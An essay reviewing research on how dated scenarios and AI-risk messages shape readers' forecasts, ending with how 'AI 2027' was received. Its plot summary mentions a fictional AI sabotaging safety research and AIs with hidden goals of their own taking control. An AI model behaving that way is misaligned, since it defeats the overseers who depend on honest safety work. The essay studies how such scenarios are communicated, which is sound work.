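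Neither kind of question is clearly better. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, events that the first group had in effect given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, so this group was far too confident. Events to which the other group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time, so this group was too cautious, but its estimates were closer. Most studies of such estimates find overconfidence like the first group's. When people give a range that should contain the truth 98% of the time, it misses about 30% of the time. Forecasters who start from a favourite year for AGI and widen it into an 80% interval may well make the interval too narrow.

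### Testing a dated AI scenario

None of these experiments gave people a dated AI scenario and then asked for their timelines, so we can only guess how large the effect would be. It could be larger than in the standard experiments, because readers spend much longer with a story than with a single number and the story gives reasons for its date. It could also be smaller, because many readers have already seen other forecasts, and readers may dismiss a story whose date seems absurdly early.

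A good test would give two groups the same story with different dates, and a third group no story. Asking for timelines again a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. Researchers should also ask a question that doesn't involve years, such as whether readers would still advise a teenager to train as a programmer. If the story's date changed readers' timelines but not this advice, it would mostly have changed how they translate their expectations about AI into years.

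## Does one scenario narrow a reader's view, and do several widen it?

Someone who has read only *AI 2027* may come to treat its route to superintelligence as the natural one. Scenario planners have long tried to prevent this kind of reliance on one future by showing people several. Researchers have tested this method since the 1980s, mostly with students who forecast sales, prices or social trends. In some experiments it made people less sure of their forecasts, but in others people who saw several scenarios became more confident than people who saw none.

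### Writing scenarios and reading them

In *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students chose their own strategic issues and forecast quantities such as a profit margin or market share, giving a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, got a different result. They gave 186 people either no scenario, one or two about how a quantity such as Chicago's murder rate might change, then asked them to forecast it over the next fifty years. People who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who had read none. Those who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who had read one.

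Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, list some of the differences between the two studies:

| | Schoemaker | Kuhn and Sniezek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | MBA students | Psychology undergraduates |
| Topic | Strategic issues they chose and knew | Social trends chosen by the researchers |
| Source of the scenarios | The students | The researchers |
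| Comparison group without scenarios | No | Yes |
| Main result | Wider ranges | Higher confidence ratings |

Schoemaker had no comparison group, so his students may have widened their ranges simply because they were thinking about the question a second time.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. A range and a confidence rating measure different things, and a student who widens her range has more reason to be confident in it. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately for this reason, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain people were about the values.

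Who writes the scenarios may also matter. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noticed that in the studies where confidence rose, people had been given finished scenarios, while in those where it fell, people had written their own. People may find alternatives more plausible if they thought of them themselves. If so, an AI scenario could leave its writers less confident and its readers more confident. A team that spends months failing to write a believable good ending learns how much it doesn't know, but its readers see only the finished text. The pattern comes from just five studies, however, and they also differ in other ways.

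Writing about a bad outcome doesn't always change the writer's mind either. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 78 students to choose an assignment due within three weeks and describe how they would complete it. Some described the best case, some the worst and some what they realistically expected. The students who wrote about the worst case did not predict a later finish than the others. Two thirds of all the students finished later than they had predicted, and a fifth missed the deadline, which none of them had expected.

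In later experiments, students disregarded pessimistic scenarios about their own work, even plausible ones. They considered such scenarios when they predicted how long someone else would need. Employees of an AI company might therefore learn less than outsiders would from a story in which the employees' own safety work fails.

### Thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested experts on real decisions. They ran workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose which ports, railways and roads to invest in for the next 30 years. The agencies invited people who knew the region, including company owners, transport executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, the experts judged each investment three times:

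1. Before seeing any scenario, they recommended for or against the investment and said how confident they were.
2. Each expert then read one of the workshop's three or four scenarios, assigned at random. They watched a video about it, discussed it in a group and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. Then they answered the original questions again.
3. The groups came together, watched the videos for all the scenarios and compared their votes. They looked for investments that would be useful in most of the futures, and then answered the questions a last time.

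A single scenario moved the experts' judgements towards whatever suited that scenario. In the workshop at an ocean port, 71% of their judgements changed after one scenario. For investments that a group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that a group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted as useful. Still, two experts with the same knowledge could give different advice because they had worked with different scenarios.

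An official who spends a day thinking about *AI 2027* could be affected in the same way. Without deciding that the scenario is likely, she may come to favour measures that would work within two years over ones that take ten, such as training a generation of inspectors. The experts who had been certain from the start were less affected, and changed only about 36% of their judgements.

Seeing all the scenarios did not make the experts less confident on average. At the port, average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after. In the workshop at a state transport department, the experts were "highly certain" of 158 out of 343 judgements before and 157 after. In each workshop, more than half of the individual judgements changed in recommendation or confidence, but the increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out. There was no comparison group because the agencies wanted everyone's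 advice, and some of the changes may have occurred only because people can answer the same question differently the second time.

### Does an opposite scenario balance the first?

A writer who worries that a frightening scenario will mislead readers might add a hopeful one. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, tested such pairs with 68 business students taking a forecasting course. The students saw graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. For each product, they forecast demand in week 21, estimated the chance that actual demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make.

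Some students saw only the graphs. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for another. For one phone, the best-case scenario described happy customers and a favourable economy, and the worst-case scenario described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so 125 was the best possible forecast. These were the results:

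| Group | Average distance of forecasts from 125 | Expected total sales from production decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No scenarios | 17 units | 665 units |
| Mild scenarios | 24 units | 628 units |
| Strong scenarios | 23 units | 643 units |

A standard forecasting program was off by only 11 units, and the best possible production plan would have sold 696. The students were also overconfident, with or without scenarios. Demand typically varied by 12.5 units around the average for the steadier products and by 25 for the more erratic ones, but the students' stated confidence implied a variation of only about 5 or 6 units for both. Yet the students who read scenarios rated their usefulness for forecasting above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

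The scenarios seem to have made the forecasts worse by leading students to give more weight to the latest figure on the graph. People who extend a graph by eye already tend to give the last point too much weight. For the steadier products, each 10 units by which the last week's demand exceeded the average raised the forecasts by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them. Goodwin and colleagues think that students believed the scenario that fitted the last point and discounted the other, so the supplier dispute seemed important if sales had just fallen, and the happy customers if sales had just risen.

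Readers of AI scenarios may do something similar with the news. After an impressive new model they may believe the scenario in which AI abilities explode, and after a disappointing one they may believe the plateau, even though they have both scenarios available each time. The comparison is limited because the students' last data point was pure noise and their scenarios had no bearing on the right answer. But a new AI model can be real evidence about the pace of progress, and an AI scenario can describe a danger that the reader had overlooked. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people choose between scenarios than about whether scenarios make forecasts worse in general.

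An opposite scenario can also change how people understand the first one. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues tested this in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), with two experiments on product demand and a stock market index. They asked people what would happen if a best-case or a worst-case scenario came true. People who had seen both scenarios gave more extreme forecasts than people who had seen only one, lower for the worst case and higher for the best, and were more confident in them. Reading the best case shouldn't change someone's forecast for the worst case, because the two describe different worlds.

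This is a contrast effect, like the one that makes a grey square look darker on a white background. Suppose a reader estimates how many programmers would lose their jobs by 2035 if AI progress stalled. She might give a lower number after also reading about an intelligence explosion, even though that scenario is not evidence about what a stall would be like. The two endings of *AI 2027* might likewise make each other seem more extreme.

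The contrast is easier to defend than the higher confidence. If the same reader uses her forecasts for the stall and the explosion as the ends of a range, the contrast will widen that range, which helps because most people's ranges are too narrow.

### How three futures can add up to 174%

None of these experiments asked people how likely the scenarios themselves were. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory of such judgements in 1994, which they called support theory. It says that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

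P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions.

The theory's main claim is that unpacking an event into cases usually increases its support. "AI causes a catastrophe" covers the same futures as "AI causes a catastrophe through a cyberattack, a pandemic, a takeover or in some other way", but the longer description reminds people of cases they had forgotten and makes each one easier to picture. Karmarkar and Kupor's list of fleas had this effect, as long as it gave no probabilities. If people judge each case separately, their probabilities tend to add up to even more than the one they give the longer description.

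A single detailed scenario unpacks one future and leaves the rest as a vague "something else". Suppose a reader considers three futures, with these invented levels of support before she reads anything:

- There is no AGI by the end of 2040 (support 3).
- AGI has arrived by then and humans are still in control (support 5).
- AGI has arrived by then and humans have lost control (support 2).

The total support is 10, so she gives the futures 30%, 50% and 20%. She reads a detailed scenario for each. While she thinks about one future, its support triples and the other two return to their old levels. Loss of control then has a support of 6, against 3 + 5 = 8 for the other two, so she judges its probability to be 6/14, or 43%. The same calculation gives 9/16, or 56%, for no AGI and 15/20, or 75%, for AGI under human control.

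| Future | Before reading | After reading, judged one at a time | Rescaled to total 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AGI by 2040 | 30% | 56% | 32% |
| AGI, humans in control | 50% | 75% | 43% |
| AGI, humans have lost control | 20% | 43% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 174% | 100% |

Exactly one of the three must happen, so their probabilities can't add up to 174%. Rescaling brings the total down to 100%, but her estimate of the chance of losing control still rises from 20% to 25%, even if the stories contained no new evidence. The least likely future gains because rescaling inflated numbers pushes them closer together.

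If she considers all three stories at once, their support is 9, 15 and 6, and her estimates return to 30%, 50% and 20%. This works only if the stories are equally persuasive. If the loss-of-control story is so gripping that its support rises sixfold while the other two triple, the numbers become 9, 15 and 12. She then gives loss of control 33%, and nobody could detect the distortion from her total because her estimates still add up to 100%.

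### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who measured the accuracy of political experts' forecasts for twenty years, had some of them imagine many possible futures for Canada, including ways it might break up, and for the Japanese economy. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, the experts' probabilities for these futures added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

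In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse. The effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. It was also larger for specialists in the topic than for other professionals, probably because specialists can supply more details.

Tetlock called experts who combine many ideas and question themselves "foxes", and those who apply one big theory to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but the scenarios raised their probabilities more. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original numbers, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. In the AI example, a hedgehog would return to a 20% chance of losing control and a fox would settle nearer 25%.

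The lower estimates may have been mistaken, though, as with the Istanbul forecasters. According to Bet On It, the exercise raised the probabilities of events that then didn't happen, which Caplan counts as a loss of accuracy. That is thin evidence, because although Canada stayed together, Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. An expert who had raised the chance of a split wasn't obviously foolish. LeCompte also describes the evidence on accuracy as limited.

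Schoemaker had even presented a version of this effect as the point of the method. He thought scenarios might help because they use one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. A manager might give a 1% chance to a future that deserves 10%. If a vivid story raises her estimate to 12%, the two errors nearly cancel out. But the same story could push someone who already said 10% to 30% or more.

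Whether a set of scenarios makes a reader's probability estimates more accurate depends on her existing views, and readers of AI scenarios differ widely in theirs. A set might help someone who has never considered that AI could be dangerous by making her less certain. A researcher who has spent years imagining ways it could go wrong may instead need to narrow the range of possibilities she takes seriously.

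### Choosing a plan

Scenarios have done better when people used them to choose a plan than when they used them to estimate a probability. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Each person explored a large set of strategies with a computer tool that used either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often chose a robust strategy, one that performs well over the full range of possible futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

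The third workshop run by Phadnis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports. The options ranged from committing to specific projects now to setting money aside and deciding later. Before the workshop, 65% of their recommendations were to commit to specific projects. After the experts had seen all the scenarios, that share fell to 50%, and support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The experts could see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible, so some may have guessed what the exercise was meant to teach them.

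People can learn from several scenarios without knowing how likely each one is. A government could compare a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2028 with one in which it arrives in 2045, and find that a system for inspecting large data centres would be useful in both, while an emergency shutdown plan matters mainly in the first.

A robust plan isn't always the best one, since it may cost a lot to protect against a future that almost certainly won't happen. The plan also depends on who picked the futures. If the set includes an extreme disaster, people who focus on worst cases will prepare for it, however unlikely it is. Planners can limit this problem by estimating how likely each future is. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach to political and business forecasting that uses several scenarios to look for surprises and assigns probabilities to possible events so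 that planners can decide what to prepare for first.

### From phones and ports to AI

The students in these experiments read a paragraph or two about a phone, with little at stake. *AI 2027* is much longer and is about whether the reader will survive. Tetlock's results suggest that its extra detail would strengthen the effects on probability estimates. Strong prior opinions should weaken them, as they did among the transport experts who were certain from the start.

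The benefits seem less likely than the problems to carry over to people reading about AI. The transport experts spent a full day with a facilitator, argued with people who had studied the other futures and went through a list of investments one by one. Most people who read about AI do so alone, and many will read only the most famous scenario. Even someone who reads a published set may have no decision to make, so she will probably use the scenarios to guess what will happen, and the evidence in favour of scenarios is weakest for that use.

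Expertise may not protect readers much either. Undergraduates and transport executives both maintained high overall confidence after several scenarios, and Tetlock's specialists inflated their probabilities more than non-specialists did. An AI researcher who can easily fill in a scenario's technical details may therefore be more likely to overrate it than a reader who finds the story far-fetched.

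## Do concrete stories change what people think about AI risk?

Several research teams have tested messages about AI, though they used stories, articles, headlines and talks that were all shorter than *AI 2027*. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, by Ward and colleagues, compares stories with statistics most directly. In that study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short text about a harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. Each text had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

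Every text raised concern, and the stories about one victim raised it more, but the difference between the two versions was only 0.06 points. Even on a scale from 1 to 5, that would be 1.5% of the range. A study this large can detect such a small difference (p = 0.016), but a campaigner would be unlikely to notice it.

Participants also found the stories about one victim more vivid, and this accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The rest was too small to distinguish from zero. How controllable the risk seemed explained none of the difference. However, the researchers did not vary vividness separately from the type of victim, so people who were more worried for some other reason may also have rated their text as more vivid.

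The most compelling text was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was also the only one set in an imagined future, which is encouraging for people who write scenarios. The others came from news reports. Extinction is harder to present through one victim's story because it would have billions of victims, none of whom exist yet. Ward and colleagues do not claim that more concern is always good, and they mention that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power.

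### Concern

Whole articles may have larger effects. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a test from April 2023 in which 350 Americans each read or watched one of seven news items about AI and extinction. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The test had no control group, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess what the researchers hope to find.

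In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about AI catastrophes. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. It increased the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which offset part of its effect.

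Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds gives more dramatic results. In a pilot by Wilson, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending about three minutes with educational material. This is weak evidence, because people may say they have changed their minds even if they would answer the same question the same way before and after.

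Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a packet of published warnings that they called "Doomsday". After reading it, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change for the effect on society, and 37 times better for safety testing. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The safety testing result is less reliable because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. The study was inconclusive about whether the packet changed views on humans losing control of AI, which is the main danger in *AI 2027*.

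The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms matters. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some versions said that nobody understands how the models "think", while others mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference. This is some evidence against the idea, raised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), that human-like descriptions contribute to fears about AI by making imagined minds vivid. But an explanation of how a recommendation system works has no plot, so a scenario in which an AI pursues secret goals could still have this effect.

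### Perceived distance

People can worry about a risk and still feel that it has nothing to do with their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to change this by making each participant the main character of a story. Their system asks people about their circumstances, writes an opening set in their lives and plans what could happen next. Participants then continue the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

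The team used AI as a tool and did not test stories about AI risk. In one experiment, 1,007 people considered cuts to science funding, and the stories had them wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, 894 people considered a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read a story by an expert about the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the scores were with the personalised stories, in standard deviations:

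| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How close the risk feels | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed attitudes to satellites much more than attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over two years. The personalised story improved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story among participants who knew little about science funding, but made almost no difference among the others. If this explanation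 is right, stories about AI will change fewer minds as more people form firm opinions about it.

The comparison with the expert's story doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while participants wrote about their own delayed treatment, so the stories differed in plot and mood as well as main character.

Specific details helped some people and put off others. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in comments about what worked and in comments about what didn't. Some participants thought nobody would wait that long, and others accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet the satellite stories changed attitudes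 more, so a story can persuade people on average even if many find fault with it.

Some participants also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. An AI scenario could have the same problem if readers remember how a character lost her job but not what a government could have done about it.

A writer can also give a risk an earlier date. In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 Americans, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, giving the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people who read any of these forecasts were more concerned about unemployment than a control group, but earlier dates generally did not increase concern. The university's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports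 that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible.

The dates also had little effect on when participants themselves expected job losses. In this experiment, a date in a short text was a much weaker anchor than the numbers in the classic studies. However, people may find early dates easier to believe now than they did in 2024.

### Probability

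Participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's test also estimated the probability of extinction. Their average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the news item. The largest increase followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone.

Arguments without a story seem to change people's minds much less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a series of casual polls by AI Impacts. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument, and then answered again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

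Even this small rise is hard to interpret. The poll included an irrelevant argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was worse than most at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling, and its overall results were similar to those of the real arguments. People who chose from ranges also gave lower probabilities from the start than people who typed a number or moved a slider. This fits the tournament's public survey, in which a new format and new examples changed estimates far more than any message described here has.

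*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

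The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This sounds like a jump of 20 points, but the average rose by only about six, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people chose the same range both times. The less people had known about the subject, the more they tended to move:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
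| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figure for experts depends on two people. The study also had no control group, one of its authors was the speaker, and people who go to a talk about extinction are not typical. The pattern for the other groups is more interesting, because it resembles the result for science funding. In both studies, the message had the most effect on people who knew least about the subject.

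### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that warnings about existential risk distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none.

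In two of the experiments, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower ratings of immediate harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of these harms lower, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The next experiment, which was larger, found a small increase that could easily be chance. In all groups, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

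The result resolves the critics' concern for individual readers. But newspapers have limited space and governments have limited staff, so warnings about extinction could still crowd out other topics in those institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

### Policy support

Fear is not always the best way to win support for a law. In Johanna's experiment, all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, which described promising efforts to reduce the risks, although the differences between the three articles were not significant. People who had read the hopeful article were also more likely to think that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest after the fearful article.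 Menon and Zhang's forecasts of job losses made people more concerned but did not increase support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They think most readers find the growth described in *AI 2027* unrealistic and can therefore easily dismiss it.

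In a test of which messages work better, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

Trippenbach and colleagues use "concrete" to mean close to everyday life. *AI 2027* is concrete in that it is detailed, but most of its events are far from anything its readers have experienced, so their test is weak evidence about whether a detailed story of extinction works better than a vague warning of it. The test also forced people to choose between themes, so existential risk would have come last even if every message had been highly persuasive. The researchers didn't measure beliefs before and after or give anyone the chance to sign a petition.

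One result suggests that stories don't always help. A message in which someone recounts how an AI therapist left them doubting what was real did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. A single sentence may be too short for a story to work, or readers may not have identified with the narrator.

### How long do the effects last?

These studies mostly asked for people's views immediately after the message, so they don't show whether any effect lasts a week. Research on other subjects suggests that stories affect beliefs for longer than statistics do. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann gave people information about imaginary products, either as a single review with a story or as a numerical summary of many reviews. After a day, the effect of the statistics on people's beliefs had faded by 73%, and the effect of the stories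 by 32%.

If concern about AI fades at rates like these, Ward and colleagues may have measured the difference between stories and statistics when it was smallest. For example, if the statistics had raised concern by 0.50 points and the stories by 0.56, then a day later 0.14 points would remain from the statistics and 0.38 from the stories, widening the gap from 0.06 to about 0.24. This could be a problem when a scenario comes with a probability, because readers may remember the story and forget the number.

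### What about *AI 2027* itself?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that used *AI 2027* or one of the videos based on it. The best-known video, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had 8.9 million views by December 2025. But Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, acknowledges that the team has no good data on who watches or whether watching changes their behaviour. On average, people watched 29% of the video, so at most about three in ten views lasted to the end.

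It isn't clear that video persuades better than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on international relations, compared an AI-generated video with three written versions, two of them without pictures. The researchers expected the video to produce stronger emotions, but it did not.

The closest thing to a test of an AI scenario is a pilot with 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram, reported in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. They had to decide whether to order an immediate strike, and 38% did. Those who did this exercise then gave higher probabilities than the other participants, by 5 to 9 percentage points, to four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next century. For example, they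 put the chance of a robust joint pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group.

This is weak evidence against the worry that stories about a race make people give up on cooperation. But the sample was tiny and came from a community that already thinks a lot about AI, and it is not reassuring that so many participants were willing to attack China.

### Did anyone become better calibrated?

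None of these studies shows that people's probabilities became more accurate. Researchers could test this by asking people who had read a scenario, and people who had not, to give probabilities for many AI developments over the following year, then comparing their answers with what happened. This would test their calibration on near-term events, but not on extinction.

Confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. At Harvard, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity, but it could equally be overconfidence. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, people also became more confident after reading scenarios that gave them little reason to.

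Researchers could also compare people's estimates with those of experts, but this can make a persuasive message look harmful. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for a similar question about extinction or disempowerment, so the Harvard audience started far above the experts and moved even higher. But the survey did not ask respondents to assume unimpeded development, and AI advanced a lot between the survey and the Harvard event, so the audience may have been moving towards the truth.

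In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates of AI risk. One commenter pointed out that it included an expert estimate of around 5%, while many participants had started with a higher number. If the experts were right, this argument did the most to make people's estimates more accurate.

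## How was AI 2027 understood by its readers and the press?

Nobody has run an experiment on *AI 2027*, so the best evidence of how people understood it is what readers, journalists and officials wrote about it. Many of them took it as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. The authors spent much of the following year explaining what they had meant by the date, and revisited it in November 2026.

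The scenario came out on 3 April 2025, and about a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Lifland told AXRP he would have given it only about a 10% chance of getting so much attention.

### Two endings, one date

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that companies advertise as personal assistants and that often bungle their tasks. The leading company, OpenBrain, is fictional because the authors did not want to single out a real one. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's AI seems to be sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*, a committee votes on whether to slow down, and readers choose between two endings.

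In the race ending, America and China settle their rivalry by building a joint AI, without knowing that the AIs on both sides have goals of their own. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and has just enough time for the fixes to work. America and China make a similar deal, but only the Chinese AI is untrustworthy. Even this ending isn't very cheerful, because power goes to between ten and a hundred technology bosses and American officials, according to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten.

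Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings to show what success might look like and which decisions would matter. He said it also worried that a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was. But AI develops on the same schedule in both versions until they split in autumn 2027. The second ending therefore showed readers that the team was unsure about the outcome, but not that it was unsure about the date, which people later misunderstood.

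AI 2027 included caveats about the date. In the foreword, the AI Futures Project called the story "one of many possible futures" and compared the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. In a footnote, the authors added that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. But they also called the story their "best guess" in the foreword. In his launch post, Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

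These descriptions are compatible, because the most likely year can still have a low probability. But someone who saw only the phrase "best guess" would reasonably have taken 2027 as the date the authors expected.

Other critics objected to the scenario's form rather than its date. According to the newsletter post *daniel kokotaljo*, Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that the scenario hides how much influence people have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The slowdown ending partly answers this, since a vote saves humanity. But OpenBrain still builds superintelligence in that ending, so readers see people choose how carefully to build it but never see them decide whether to build it at all.

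### Why 2027?

When the team started writing, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, when the draft was nearly finished. Alexander admitted that the team kept 2027 partly because the date "would be annoying to change". Lifland's median was 2031, but he said the story was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than deciding by committee. The other authors thought 2027 was plausible enough to go along with.

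One reader asked why the team had not picked 2029 or 2030, between the two medians, and said that using the most likely year felt a bit disingenuous. Lifland replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine if the authors are open about it. Another reader defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list only four months of work when asked to write out the steps, because nobody can name the likely delays in advance. The list is more useful to a colleague who wants to improve the plan, while the six-month estimate is more useful to a customer waiting for the result.

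AI researchers could use a scenario that assumed no delays to argue about each step, but most of the public, including parents and ministers, mainly wanted to know when to expect the outcome.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI risk, anticipated the problem in April 2025. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he called the story unrealistically smooth because it left out the wars, tariffs and new laws that could slow AI down. He predicted that people would look back and think the scenario had been too fast, and he wished the authors had put that warning somewhere more visible than a footnote.

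Yet Harms may have overread the scenario himself. He complained that other commentators were burying what he saw as the main point, that the authors predicted a strong chance of all humans being "(effectively) dead in 6 years". This is hard to reconcile with Lifland's numbers. He gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, and he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%. Even if every AGI were misaligned, extinction by 2031 would be less than 25% likely. Harms may have meant "effectively" to include people who are alive but have lost control, and Kokotajlo expected AGI sooner. Still, if an expert who admired the scenario could mistake its more likely ending for something close to a forecast, the press was unlikely to do better.

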